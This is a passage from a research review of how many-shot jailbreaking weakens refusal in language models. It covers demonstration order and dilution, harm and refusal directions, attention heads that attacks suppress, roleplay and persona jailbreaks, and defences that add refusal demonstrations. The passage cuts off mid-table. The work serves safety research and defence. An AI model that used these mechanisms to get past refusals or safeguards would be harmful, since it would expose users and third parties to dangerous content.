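Adding benign demonstrations dilutes the harmful ones and lowers harmful compliance, which is hard to reconcile with a single "comply" signal. If both kinds of demonstration produced the same task vector, adding benign ones should have strengthened it. Literal copying is also hard to reconcile with the drop, because benign replies open compliantly too and give induction heads more of those openings to copy. Recency can't explain the drop because the benign demonstrations came first by default, so adding more of them left the harmful ones next to the request.

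Dai and Patel suggest that benign demonstrations reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. Ordinary Bayesian updating only weakly supports this. In the earlier example with three invented characters, following the four answered harmful requests with four good answers to harmless questions would cut the probability of the malicious character from 8.9% to 0.6%. But the probability of the indiscriminate helper would rise to 97.1%, and that of the Assistant only from 2.1% to 2.3%. The Assistant and the helper answer harmless questions equally well, so these answers don't change their relative odds.

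If a model averages over demonstrations, adding benign ones should dilute the effect of harmful ones. Suppose that each harmful demonstration contributes one unit, benign ones and the rest of the prompt contribute nothing, and the rest of the prompt has as much weight as 16 demonstrations. With 32 harmful demonstrations, the average is 32/48, or 67% of its maximum. Adding 32 benign ones lowers it to 32/80, or 40%. This dilution occurs in both the averaging attention head and the averaged form of the implicit fine-tuning formula.

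Averaging doesn't fully explain Llama's results, however. With 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations in the prompt, its compliance was 10.5 percentage points lower than with no demonstrations. If the benign demonstrations had no effect of their own, they could only shrink the effect of the harmful ones towards zero. Something in the mixed prompt must have pushed Llama towards refusal, either the benign replies or some other feature of a long conversation.

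### The training stage that removed amplification

OLMo's developers publish a version of the model from each stage of training, so Dai and Patel could repeat the test on three versions of OLMo-3.1-32B. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, meaning that 31 benign demonstrations raised the odds of harmful compliance by about 38%. After DPO, the preference-training stage, β₂ was −0.011 and no longer significantly different from zero. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered compliance overall, but β₂ stayed near zero, at −0.012.

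The supervised version behaved as if answering harmless requests and answering harmful ones were partly the same task, so a single "comply" signal fits it better than it fits any of the finished models, except perhaps GPT-OSS-20B. After DPO, the model followed the harmful-count hypothesis, as exact Bayesian inference predicts.

The comparison shows at which stage the change happened, but not what caused it. DPO introduced a new training objective and new data together, and either could have separated the two kinds of compliance. Dai and Patel also leave open whether the model's internal representations separated. One could check by building a function vector from benign demonstrations in each version and adding it to a harmful request. If DPO separated the two tasks internally, the vector should raise compliance in the supervised version and have little effect in the later ones.

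### Recent examples count for more

Dai and Patel next changed only the order of the demonstrations. With 32 harmful and 32 benign demonstrations, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last. It was lower when the two kinds alternated or came in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Putting the harmful ones last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Order made almost no difference in GPT-OSS-20B.

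The pattern was less consistent at other proportions. When three-quarters of the demonstrations were harmful, Gemma complied slightly more often with the alternating order (72.5%) than with the harmful ones last (68.3%). But the alternating prompt had only 16 benign demonstrations and ended with 32 harmful ones in a row, so the two prompts were nearly the same close to the request.

A Bayesian who treats the demonstrations as exchangeable would give the same answer for every order. Chlon and colleagues apply their count of extra bits to order effects too. Let *b* be the prediction of an ideal Bayesian and *q*_g the model's prediction when the examples come in order *g*. The cost then splits into two parts:

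$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g) = \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the number of extra bits, *q̄* is the prediction averaged over orders, and *J* is the excess from using one order instead of that average. A bound from the same paper gives a rough estimate for refusal. If the two extreme orders are equally likely, a gap of 35 points adds at least 0.04 bits per reply relative to any Bayesian predictor that ignores order. That is about twice the total excess that Chlon and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B on binary symbols.

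They apply the formula only where order carries no information about the task, a condition that a conversation may not meet.

### Can forgetting explain recency?

The obvious repair is to let old evidence fade, as in the coin-flip experiments. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, tested this with rolls of a biased die and numbers from a bell curve, changing the source halfway through each sequence. In all six models, the best-fitting version gave less weight to older observations, and instruction-tuned models discounted them more strongly than base models did. With two possible tasks, their rule becomes

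$$L_n = \gamma L_{n-1} + e_n$$

where *L*ₙ is the log-odds after *n* demonstrations, *e*ₙ is the evidence from the latest one and γ is the discount. The table applies the rule to Dai and Patel's orders. It assumes that each harmful demonstration supplies one unit of evidence and each benign one supplies none, and it leaves out the prior.

| Position of the 32 harmful demonstrations | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.8 |
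|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 32 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| Alternating, with a benign one at the end | 32 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Middle | 32 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| First | 32 | 0.3 | under 0.01 |

Either discount below 1 ranks the orders roughly correctly. Dai and Patel found almost no difference between the first and middle positions, which favours the stronger discount of 0.8. But at that discount, the accumulated evidence cannot exceed five demonstrations' worth, and nearly all of it comes from the last 20. Many-shot jailbreaking kept becoming more effective on Claude 2.0 as the number of demonstrations rose from 128 to 205. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but one constant discount is unlikely to explain both results.

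The rule also fits the dilution results poorly. Because the prior fades too, a long run of uninformative benign demonstrations would raise a refusing model's log-odds of complying towards zero, and so its compliance rate towards 50%. In Llama and Gemma, compliance fell instead.

### A mechanism for recency in attention heads

Later examples might have more influence because of how attention works, not because of what a model infers about the task. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced in-context learning in three small base models, mainly Qwen3-4B, using prompts that paired two kinds of sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". About 90 "reader" heads in the upper layers attend from the end of the prompt to the labels of sentences that match the new sentence. Their attention scores rise by 0.5–0.85 on a natural-log scale from the first label to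 the last, so the last label gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first.

A group of 24 "brake" heads counteracts this by lowering the score of the most recent label. Ablating them increased the model's log-probability preference for the correct label by an average of 1.39, but also made it favour whichever label came last. With the heads intact, changing the order had no effect on average, but it moved the result by more than 1 on half of the prompts.

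If similar heads operate on harmful demonstrations, the recency effect could occur because the readers' bias is stronger than the brakes. Ablating the brakes should then widen the gap between putting harmful demonstrations last and putting them first. The analogy is uncertain, because choosing between two labels is much simpler than deciding whether to refuse. But other work also links position effects to particular heads. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) tried to explain why the damage from one wrong example depends on its position by looking for heads that attend heavily to one position and whose output changes sharply when the example there is wrong.

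Dai and Patel tested order only with 64 demonstrations, so it is unclear whether the recency effect would fade in much longer prompts. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that with more examples, models become less sensitive to order on tasks that need no reasoning, but more sensitive when the examples contain worked reasoning. The effect of a single refusal also depends on its position, so *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* places it immediately before the reply.

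### Copying the format without complying

Dai and Patel tested whether harmful demonstrations work by getting the model to repeat earlier replies. If so, the model should pick up format and compliance together. They started every demonstrated reply with the same words, either the neutral "Answer:" or a phrase agreeing to help. They measured how often the model copied these words, and measured compliance separately in prompts without them. The table shows results for 64 demonstrations, with ranges across prompts in which a quarter, half or three-quarters of the demonstrations were harmful.

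| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that copied the neutral opening | 86–92% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Change in compliance from no demonstrations, in points | −10.5 to +17.0 | +33.6 to +41.9 |
| Refusals that copied the agreeing phrase, with half harmful | 51.5% | 0.1% |

Llama copied the examples' format almost regardless of whether it complied with the request. In about half of its refusals, it first agreed to help and then declined. The first few words of Llama's reply therefore don't determine whether it complies, even though attackers can often overcome refusal in other models by writing those words in advance.

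Gemma's compliance rose by more than 30 points even though it hardly ever copied the neutral opening, so literal copying of the first words can't explain the rise. When Gemma refused, it also dropped the demonstrated format, which suggests that its refusal determines the whole reply. OLMo fell between the two, copying the agreeing phrase in 15–18% of refusals and 54–70% of compliant replies.

The agreeing phrase also raised the compliance rate by 9–16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19–23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may have made Gemma more cautious or disrupted its normal way of answering. If it made Gemma more cautious, the same words count as evidence for compliance in some models and against it in another.

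Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the examples' layout from that of their meaning when studying broad misalignment in Gemini 3.1 Pro. When reckless financial advice was shown as ordinary demonstrations, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 37.5% of the time. With the same advice in question-and-answer form, the rate was 0% when a label described it as negative examples and 0.8% when a label described it as case reports about third parties. The effect depended on whether the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue. This suggests that the model infers a task or persona from the examples rather than responding only to their repeated layout, although the test didn't measure refusal of harmful requests.

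### Length as a rival cause

Adding demonstrations also makes a prompt longer, and length might weaken refusal whatever the text contains. Kim and colleagues found that context length mattered more to the success of many-shot attacks than the content of the examples. Dai and Patel's results are hard to reconcile with this, since compliance rose with the share of harmful demonstrations even when the total number stayed fixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding benign demonstrations lowered compliance even though it made the prompt longer. The two teams used different instructions, conversation formats and test requests, so the conflict remains unresolved.

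Context length alone has no consistent effect on refusal. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks that required tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of related or unrelated text. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the abstract, or to about half its original level according to the results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast also could not complete harmless tasks, so its falling refusal rate may partly reflect a general breakdown.

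Long prompts can also hide harmful text among harmless text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested this effect separately from that of length in 15 settings of guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content. Chen, Wu and Hu placed a harmful passage in neutral text and increased the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. The average detection rate fell from 76% to 25%. When copies of the harmful passage filled the same space, the rate fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from the shrinking share of harmful text.

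A prompt full of harmful demonstrations resembles the repeated passages more than the neutral text, so a failure to notice harm seems a less likely explanation for many-shot jailbreaking. That explanation is more plausible when the demonstrations are benign, but then adding benign demonstrations should raise harmful compliance, and in Llama and Gemma it lowered it.

### Separating length from content in the activations

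Length is also a problem for studies that compare activations with and without demonstrations. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) measured this on ordinary classification, using 12 open models and Ukrainian news articles. Let *h*₀ be the activation at the point of classification without demonstrations, *h*_d the activation with them, and *h*_r the activation when random text of equal length replaces them. The part of the shift attributed to content is

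$$\Delta_{\text{content}} = [1-\cos(h_0,h_d)] - [1-\cos(h_0,h_r)]$$

Each bracketed term is zero when the two activations point in the same direction. In Llama 3.3 70B, the shift was 0.319 with demonstrations and 0.252 with random text, so length could account for 79% of the shift. In Granite 8B, length could account for 14%. The paper's summary lists the length share as 40–79%, but the share is less than half for 10 of the 12 models in its measurements.

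The total shift didn't predict whether demonstrations improved a model's accuracy. The content part predicted it moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across ten models, or 0.50 without Granite. But the subtraction isolates content only roughly, because random text could move the activation in a different direction from real demonstrations. Models also rarely see random tokens in training, so random text differs from demonstrations in more than meaning.

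Ovcharov then stopped the final token of Llama 3.3 70B from attending to the demonstrations, while leaving them in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, compared with 58.3% without demonstrations. Ovcharov takes this as causal proof that the content was harming the model's performance, but the rise is only about seven of the 204 test articles. The experiment also used a single, compressed version of the model.

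Researchers could apply both controls to the drift across the refusal map that Chen, Zhang and colleagues observed. The attention mask would require two runs. The first would stop only the assistant-start tokens from attending to the demonstrations, so the request's tokens could still attend to them and pass the information on. The second would block the request's tokens as well. If refusal returned only in the second run, the demonstrations must have changed how the model processed the request.

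## Where between recognising harm and replying refusal is lost

To refuse a request, a model has to recognise it as harmful, turn that recognition into a tendency towards refusal at the assistant-start tokens, and then write the refusal. Harmful demonstrations could interrupt any of these steps, and the reply would look the same whichever one failed. Researchers have studied which step fails in several kinds of attack, but hardly ever in prompts with harmful demonstrations, so most of their findings apply to many-shot jailbreaking only by analogy.

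### Two signals at two tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) read activations at the last token of the request and at the last template token before the reply. They chose these tokens because chat models refused harmful requests much less often when the prompt left out the template tokens after the request. This suggested that refusal forms at the template tokens, at least in some cases.

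They first recorded where harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered lay in activation space. Then they added the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the mistakes grouped by content, so a harmful request lay near other harmful requests even if the model answered it. At the last template token, the mistakes grouped by whether the model answered or refused.

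The harmfulness direction is the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, taken at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, its alignment with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. But steering along either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone can't show that the two directions have different functions.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test that requires different words for recognising harm and for refusing. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The table shows the typical answers. The researchers added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests and subtracted it from harmful ones.

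| Request | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No | No |

On harmless requests, the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer, but the refusal direction doesn't. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges the request, while the refusal direction triggers words of refusal without changing that judgment.

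The second half of that conclusion is weaker. If the refusal direction pushes the model to say "No" regardless of its judgment, we can't infer that judgment from the answer. On harmful requests, the refusal direction produces the wrong answer. The test does show that the directions have different effects. In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't refusing, since a model that refused would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may mediate refusal in a shallow way, by eliciting words that carry a sense of refusal.

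They also measured both signals in jailbreak prompts that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates, but did not test harmful demonstrations. The refusal signal was weak across these attacks, while the harmfulness signal stayed strong in some of them. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on whether it represented them as harmful. If demonstrations work like a small amount of harmful fine-tuning, as the implicit fine-tuning theory suggests, they should leave the harmfulness signal at the request mostly intact.

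### What refusal depends on

Models can recognise harm without refusal training. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that harmful and harmless requests were linearly separable in 12 models, including base models and versions edited to stop refusing.

Models seem to learn refusal mostly after pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B with its nearest equivalent in the base model and found an alignment of only 0.155. Directions representing moral content were almost in their final form by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them by about 40 degrees without rebuilding them.

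Reblitz-Richardson also estimated how many dimensions the activations effectively use at the template token where the model is about to answer. The estimates ranged from 8.6 to 14.7 across four models, compared with more than 33 at tokens inside the text in the three models with reported values. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions can look fairly well aligned by chance. Chance alignments reached 0.41 in OLMo, so a small overlap at this token means little without a chance baseline.

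To find out what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo's moral representation between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping more of the representation had a larger effect on the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusal stopped growing at about the level produced by a single harm direction. This suggests that context could disrupt refusal by interfering with one narrow signal while leaving the model's wider understanding of the request intact. However, refusal in Llama-3.1-8B depended on broader moral content, and none of the tests in either model used harmful demonstrations.

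### From detecting harm to producing refusal

If refusal depends on an earlier harm signal, some component must carry that signal forward. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, searched for the attention heads involved, using pairs of prompts that differed by one word, such as a dangerous object swapped for a harmless one. They classed a head as a detection head if the last token of the prompt attended much more to the changed word when it was harmful. Refusal heads were those that wrote most strongly along a refusal direction while the model generated its reply.

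They then patched only the detection heads' outputs, in both directions. Let *R*_h be the refusal heads' contribution on the harmful prompt and *R*_n their contribution on the neutral one. An arrow marks a run with patched detection heads, so *R*_h←n is the contribution on the harmful prompt when those heads carry outputs from the neutral one. The share of the gap explained by the detection heads is

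$$\text{removing harm}=\frac{R_h-R_{h\leftarrow n}}{R_h-R_n},\qquad \text{inserting harm}=\frac{R_{n\leftarrow h}-R_n}{R_h-R_n}$$

| Model | Removing harm | Inserting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

In five of the six models, the refusal heads clearly respond to the detection heads. Because everything before the detection heads stayed the same, a shared earlier cause can't explain the link.

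The difference between the two columns suggests backup routes. Adding a harm signal to the detection heads on a neutral prompt produces much of the refusal activity, but removing the signal on a harmful prompt reduces that activity by at most about a third. Other components presumably still detect the harmful word, so an attack that disabled only the detection heads might leave much of the refusal signal in place.

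Llama 3 8B is an exception, which matters because its close relative Llama 3.1 8B appears in many of the studies of harmful demonstrations. Chu and colleagues suggest that the model's route from detecting harm to refusing is more spread out or partly bypasses these heads. Their method looks for attention to a single harmful word, so it could also miss heads that recognise harm from the meaning of a whole sentence. The patching used single requests without demonstrations, so it maps the ordinary route but not where a long run of examples interrupts it.

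### Heads that attacks suppress and heads that stay active

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, measured how much each attention head's output at the end of the prompt contributed to the refusal direction in a middle layer. They compared these contributions across harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and the same harmful requests inside a successful attack.

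A head's scores on two kinds of prompt form two distributions, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The overlap between them is

$$\text{OVL}=\int \min\big(p_1(x),\,p_2(x)\big)\,dx$$

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they never overlap. Yin and colleagues kept the heads with an overlap below 0.5 between harmful and harmless requests, since these respond to harm. They then looked for those whose scores changed substantially under attack. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attacks lowered the scores of 21 heads and raised those of 17. Another 80 responded to harm but stayed about the same under attack. More than 60% of the heads whose scores fell were in the first four layers, while most of those whose scores rose were in layers 5 to 12. The split was similar in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

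To test whether suppressing these heads can cause compliance, Yin and colleagues pushed the heads' outputs away from refusal while the model read ordinary harmful requests. Changing eight heads raised the attack success rate from about zero to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2. Changing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%. Suppressing a few specific heads is therefore enough to make both models comply with most of these requests, though the researchers don't claim that real attacks work only this way.

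The evidence that a harm signal survives the attack is harder to interpret, because the strengthened heads may be reacting to suspicious wording in the attack instead of preserving the model's recognition of harm in the request. The team summed the contributions of different parts of the prompt to each head's score. The original request affected the suppressed and strengthened heads about equally. The difference came from the attack text, which lowered the typical score of the suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of the strengthened heads by about as much.

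Average activity in the middle layers was also lower during attacks than on plain harmful requests, by 44% in Llama 2 and 28% in Llama 3. This average ignored whether each head pushed toward or away from refusal, so a head pushing strongly away from it counted as active.

This study is unusual in including many-shot jailbreaking among its attacks. But the team pooled it with three or more other methods, and only 176 successful attacks on Llama 3 and 378 on Llama 2 met their criteria. The pooled results can't show whether harmful demonstrations suppress the same heads.

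Harmful demonstrations make the problem with the attack text worse because they are full of harmful content themselves. A strong harm signal at the end of the prompt could come from these earlier exchanges, even if the model no longer represents the final request as harmful. To measure the signal from the request alone, an experimenter has to subtract the surrounding text's contribution.

### How the roleplay study located the loss

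Chowdhury, Chang and Li (*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, 2026) addressed this problem with matched requests. For each harmful request from two public test sets, they wrote a benign one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They placed both in the same roleplay prompt, which gave the model a role and a scenario before the request and further instructions after it. Because the surrounding text was identical, subtracting the average activation for benign requests from the average for harmful ones removed most of what that text contributed.

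They calculated this difference separately over the tokens of the request and over the assistant-start tokens. In each place, they compared the difference in plain prompts, *r*, with the difference inside the roleplay prompt, δ:

$$\rho=\frac{\langle\delta,r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^{2}}$$

A score of 1 means roleplay leaves the original difference at full strength, and 0 means none of it remains along the original direction. If *r* is (4, 0) and δ is (3, 2), the score is 12/16, or 0.75. The second component of δ doesn't affect the score because plain harmful and benign requests don't differ in that direction.

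The team tried four roleplay prompts on four chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, one each from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 41.0–99.4% in plain prompts to 0–10.4% under roleplay. Three models still refused enough requests for a comparison, and the team scored how clearly their late layers distinguished a harmful request from its benign twin. When roleplay overcame refusal, the score was 0.75–0.80 at the request but only 0.09–0.14 at the assistant-start tokens, so most of the distinction was lost between reading the request and starting the reply.

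In Gemma, the difference both shrank and turned further from its original direction between the request and the assistant-start tokens. It kept about 95% of its original length at the request and about 25% at the assistant-start tokens. Combined with scores of 0.80 and 0.11, these lengths imply an alignment with the original direction of roughly 0.85 at the request and 0.46 at the assistant-start tokens.

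Most of the drop in the score occurred even when roleplay attacks failed. When a model still refused under roleplay, the score at the assistant-start tokens was 0.26–0.30, which is higher than in successful attacks but far below 1. Either a small part of the original signal is enough to produce refusal, or much of the drop is a side effect of putting any request inside a long prompt.

The roleplay instructions after the request could affect the assistant-start tokens but not the request's tokens, because a token can't attend to later text. Some of the loss between the two sets of tokens may therefore reflect these extra instructions. Harmful demonstrations would allow a cleaner comparison because they all come before the request, where both sets of tokens can attend to them.

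### Repairing the signal

Chowdhury and colleagues tested causation by adding the missing difference, *r* − δ, to the assistant-start activations during roleplay. At the best settings, this restored refusal in 100% of cases. Removing the original difference from plain harmful prompts produced non-refusal rates as high as 96.8%.

These results show that the assistant-start activations can control refusal, but not that restoring exactly what roleplay removed is enough, because the team often added more than that. Strengths went as high as three times the missing amount, and the plan for Qwen3 used only 2.5 times that amount. The team also built and tested the corrections on the same requests, and describes this part of the work as exploratory.

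Their patching experiments used separate test requests. They divided each roleplay prompt into persona, scenario and closing instructions, then tested every combination. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by an average of 38.4 percentage points, and adding a persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points. They then took prompts without a persona and replaced the model's internal outputs at the assistant-start tokens with those from a prompt that lacked one component.

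In Llama, replacing the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with those from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points on 258 held-out requests. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have this effect. Inserting the three heads' outputs from the prompt with the scenario into the prompt without it raised compliance by only 20.5 points. The scenario's effect therefore depends heavily on these heads, but they can't fully reproduce it by themselves.

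The closing instructions acted mainly through other parts of the network. Replacing the MLP output in layer 10 cut harmful compliance by 33.3 points, and replacing three attention heads in layer 12 cut it by 29.5. So even one roleplay prompt can weaken refusal through several components. Chowdhury and colleagues did not show that any of these components causes the lower score at the assistant-start tokens. Zhong and Li's persona vector affected refusal in later layers of Llama, from layer 20 onwards, but that was also where they added it.

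The system message is a confounder because, in every model except Gemma, the plain prompts in the main comparison included a short system message that the roleplay prompts left out. Gemma showed the same pattern of scores, so the missing message can't be the whole explanation. The study did not test harmful demonstrations, but its matched requests and separate measurements could be used to study them with almost no changes.

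### Different attacks lose different signals

Some other attacks differ from roleplay. *HARC* measured the harmfulness signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal at the template token in Llama-3.1-8B for three types of successful jailbreak. None of these jailbreaks used harmful demonstrations. The table shows the results at layer 27, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular.

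| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewriting the request | Suppressed | Active |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Persona framing is consistent with the roleplay result. A rewritten request may lose its harmfulness signal because its wording looks less harmful, and code may hide the request from the model entirely. The model answered the rewritten requests even though its refusal signal was active, so measuring that signal at one layer is not enough to predict the reply.

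The table may exaggerate the differences. The researchers computed their directions from a set of harmful requests and a separate collection of ordinary chatbot prompts. The two sets differ in style and topic as well as harm, so code could score low on the harmfulness direction partly because it doesn't look like a typical harmful request. Pairs of harmful and harmless code prompts, matched in style and topic, would help show how much this affects the scores.

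The point where refusal is lost may also differ between models, even under the same attack. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that rewording harmful requests to look harmless affected features associated with harm in Gemma, but seemed to affect them less in Llama.

### Recognising harm during the reply

Recognition can also return after the model has started to comply. *HARC* averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply. For persona framing and rewriting, both the harmfulness and refusal signals were strong in this average, but the model kept answering. The signals were weaker for requests disguised as code. *TrajGuard* (2026) similarly found that, on average across jailbreaks of three models, activations often looked benign at the end of the prompt and then moved towards the harmful region as the reply continued.

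Some of this recovery is expected, because the model is now reading the harmful text it has just written. Still, it means that recognising harm at some point isn't enough for refusal. With harmful demonstrations, this could happen even earlier: a model may recognise the harmful text in the demonstrated answers before it reaches the final request, and still not refuse.

Conversations that escalate over several turns are a closer comparison, because their context accumulates as demonstrations do. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) examined three such attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. A direction computed at the end of the user's message separated harmful conversations from benign ones more clearly as the conversations progressed. A second direction, separating successful attacks from failed ones, was less consistent and only weakly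 aligned with the first.

Separation was strongest when the model could read the full conversation, and it generally fell when the researchers removed the earlier turns or merged the conversation into one message. This suggests that accumulated context does not necessarily hide harm and may make it easier to detect.

The comparison with demonstrations has limits. Husieva and Alvarez point out that later turns in these attacks often state the harmful goal more openly, whereas a many-shot prompt can end with the same request no matter how many demonstrations precede it. Their main direction also comes from comparing whole conversations, so it may pick up harm in earlier turns. They didn't test harmful demonstrations or change activations to test causation.

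### What harmful demonstrations might erase

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues plotted the drift caused by actual harmful demonstrations, but this drift could reflect either weaker recognition of harm or a weaker push to refuse. They measured it only at the final token. If that was a template token, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the drift mainly reflects whether the model will refuse, which depends partly on recognising harm.

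An experimenter could use Chowdhury and colleagues' scores to tell these cases apart. They would put the same harmful demonstrations before a harmful request and before its benign twin, then measure the difference between the two runs at the request and at the assistant-start tokens. The harm in the demonstrations would be present in both runs, so it would mostly cancel out. In the table, a score of 1 means the difference is as strong as it is without demonstrations.

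| Effect of the demonstrations | Score at the request | Score at the assistant-start tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The request no longer seems harmful | Falls | Falls |
| The harm signal no longer produces a push to refuse | Stays near 1 | Falls |
| A task vector or copying outweighs refusal | Stays near 1 | Stays near 1 |

As with the drift, benign demonstrations of equal length would be needed as a control. The experimenter should also compare requests the model answers with requests it still refuses after the same number of demonstrations, because the roleplay scores at the assistant-start tokens were low even when models refused. A score that falls equally in both groups would not explain compliance.

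Activation patching could then test whether the demonstrations suppress refusal by changing how the model processes the request. The experimenter would copy the activations at the request's tokens from a run without demonstrations into the many-shot run. They would do this at every layer, because later layers could otherwise draw on the demonstrations again. If refusal returned, the demonstrations must work at least partly by changing how the model processes the request. If the model still complied, the demonstrations must influence the reply by another route, and patching the assistant-start tokens would show whether that route passes through those tokens.

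Dai and Patel's results indirectly suggest that models still recognise harm after many harmful demonstrations. In Llama and Gemma, harmful demonstrations generally raised compliance while benign ones lowered it, so these models must have distinguished them even in long prompts. If each harmful demonstration made later harmful requests seem more innocent, later demonstrations should have acted increasingly like benign ones, lowering compliance. But a model could still recognise harm in a demonstration that includes a detailed answer after it had stopped recognising harm in a request alone.

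Asking the model Zhao and colleagues' question about whether a request could cause harm would be an easier check, and it would work on closed models. The experimenter would ask the question about the final request after different numbers of demonstrations. The demonstrations might make the model more likely to answer with an agreeable word such as "Certainly" whether or not it detects harm, so half of the tests should swap the meanings of the two answers.

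## What brings refusal back

A prompt can't damage a model's refusal mechanism because it doesn't change the weights, so the model refuses as before in a new conversation. A more informative test is whether refusal returns while the harmful demonstrations are still in the prompt. If a small addition restores it, the model must still have access to whatever it needs to refuse. But a strong enough push towards refusal would make a model reject any request, so recovery is evidence about the cause only if the model still answers harmless requests.

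### Refusals placed before the attack

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) used demonstrations both to break refusal and to defend it. In the defence, the developer opens every conversation with one or two examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, two such examples cut the success rate of adversarial suffixes optimised on other models from 60% to 4%. When the attacker could optimise the suffix against the defended model itself, the rate fell only from 95% to 75%.

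Their explanation is Bayesian. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe way of answering, with a starting weight λ on the harmful one. Each harmful demonstration favours the harmful way by at least Δ on a natural-log scale. To bring the model's expected harmfulness within ε of the purely harmful way, it is enough to show *k* demonstrations, where

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\lambda}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

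For refusals, 1 − λ replaces λ in the formula. With λ = 0.001, Δ = ln 2 and ε = 0.1, it requires 15 harmful demonstrations but only five refusals, because the model is already more likely to refuse.

The formula covers prompts that contain only one kind of demonstration. Once an attacker has added harmful demonstrations, the model is less likely to refuse, and refusal demonstrations lose their initial advantage. The table shows how often harmful demonstrations succeeded on Vicuna-7B when the developer's refusal demonstrations came first.

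| Refusals at the start | 1 harmful demonstration | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| One | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| Two | 1% | 36% | 56% |

By a rough conversion to log-odds, the first refusal demonstration cancelled about half a harmful demonstration when there were five harmful ones, and nearly four when there were ten. The second refusal cancelled less than a third of one in either case. If both kinds of demonstration had equal weight, each refusal would cancel one harmful demonstration.

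Refusals placed at the start of the prompt did little against longer attacks. In the original many-shot jailbreaking experiments, with 205 harmful demonstrations and deceptive requests, they lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Written warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%.

### One refusal after the request

Wei and colleagues mentioned that a developer could put the refusals after the existing conversation instead. In May 2026, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reported a test of this with one fixed example, placed after the final request. In the example, a user asks how to get past security checks and the assistant declines in two short sentences. The table shows the percentage of many-shot attacks that succeeded on two public sets of harmful requests.

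| Model | HarmBench, undefended | HarmBench, refusal appended | AdvBench, undefended | AdvBench, refusal appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
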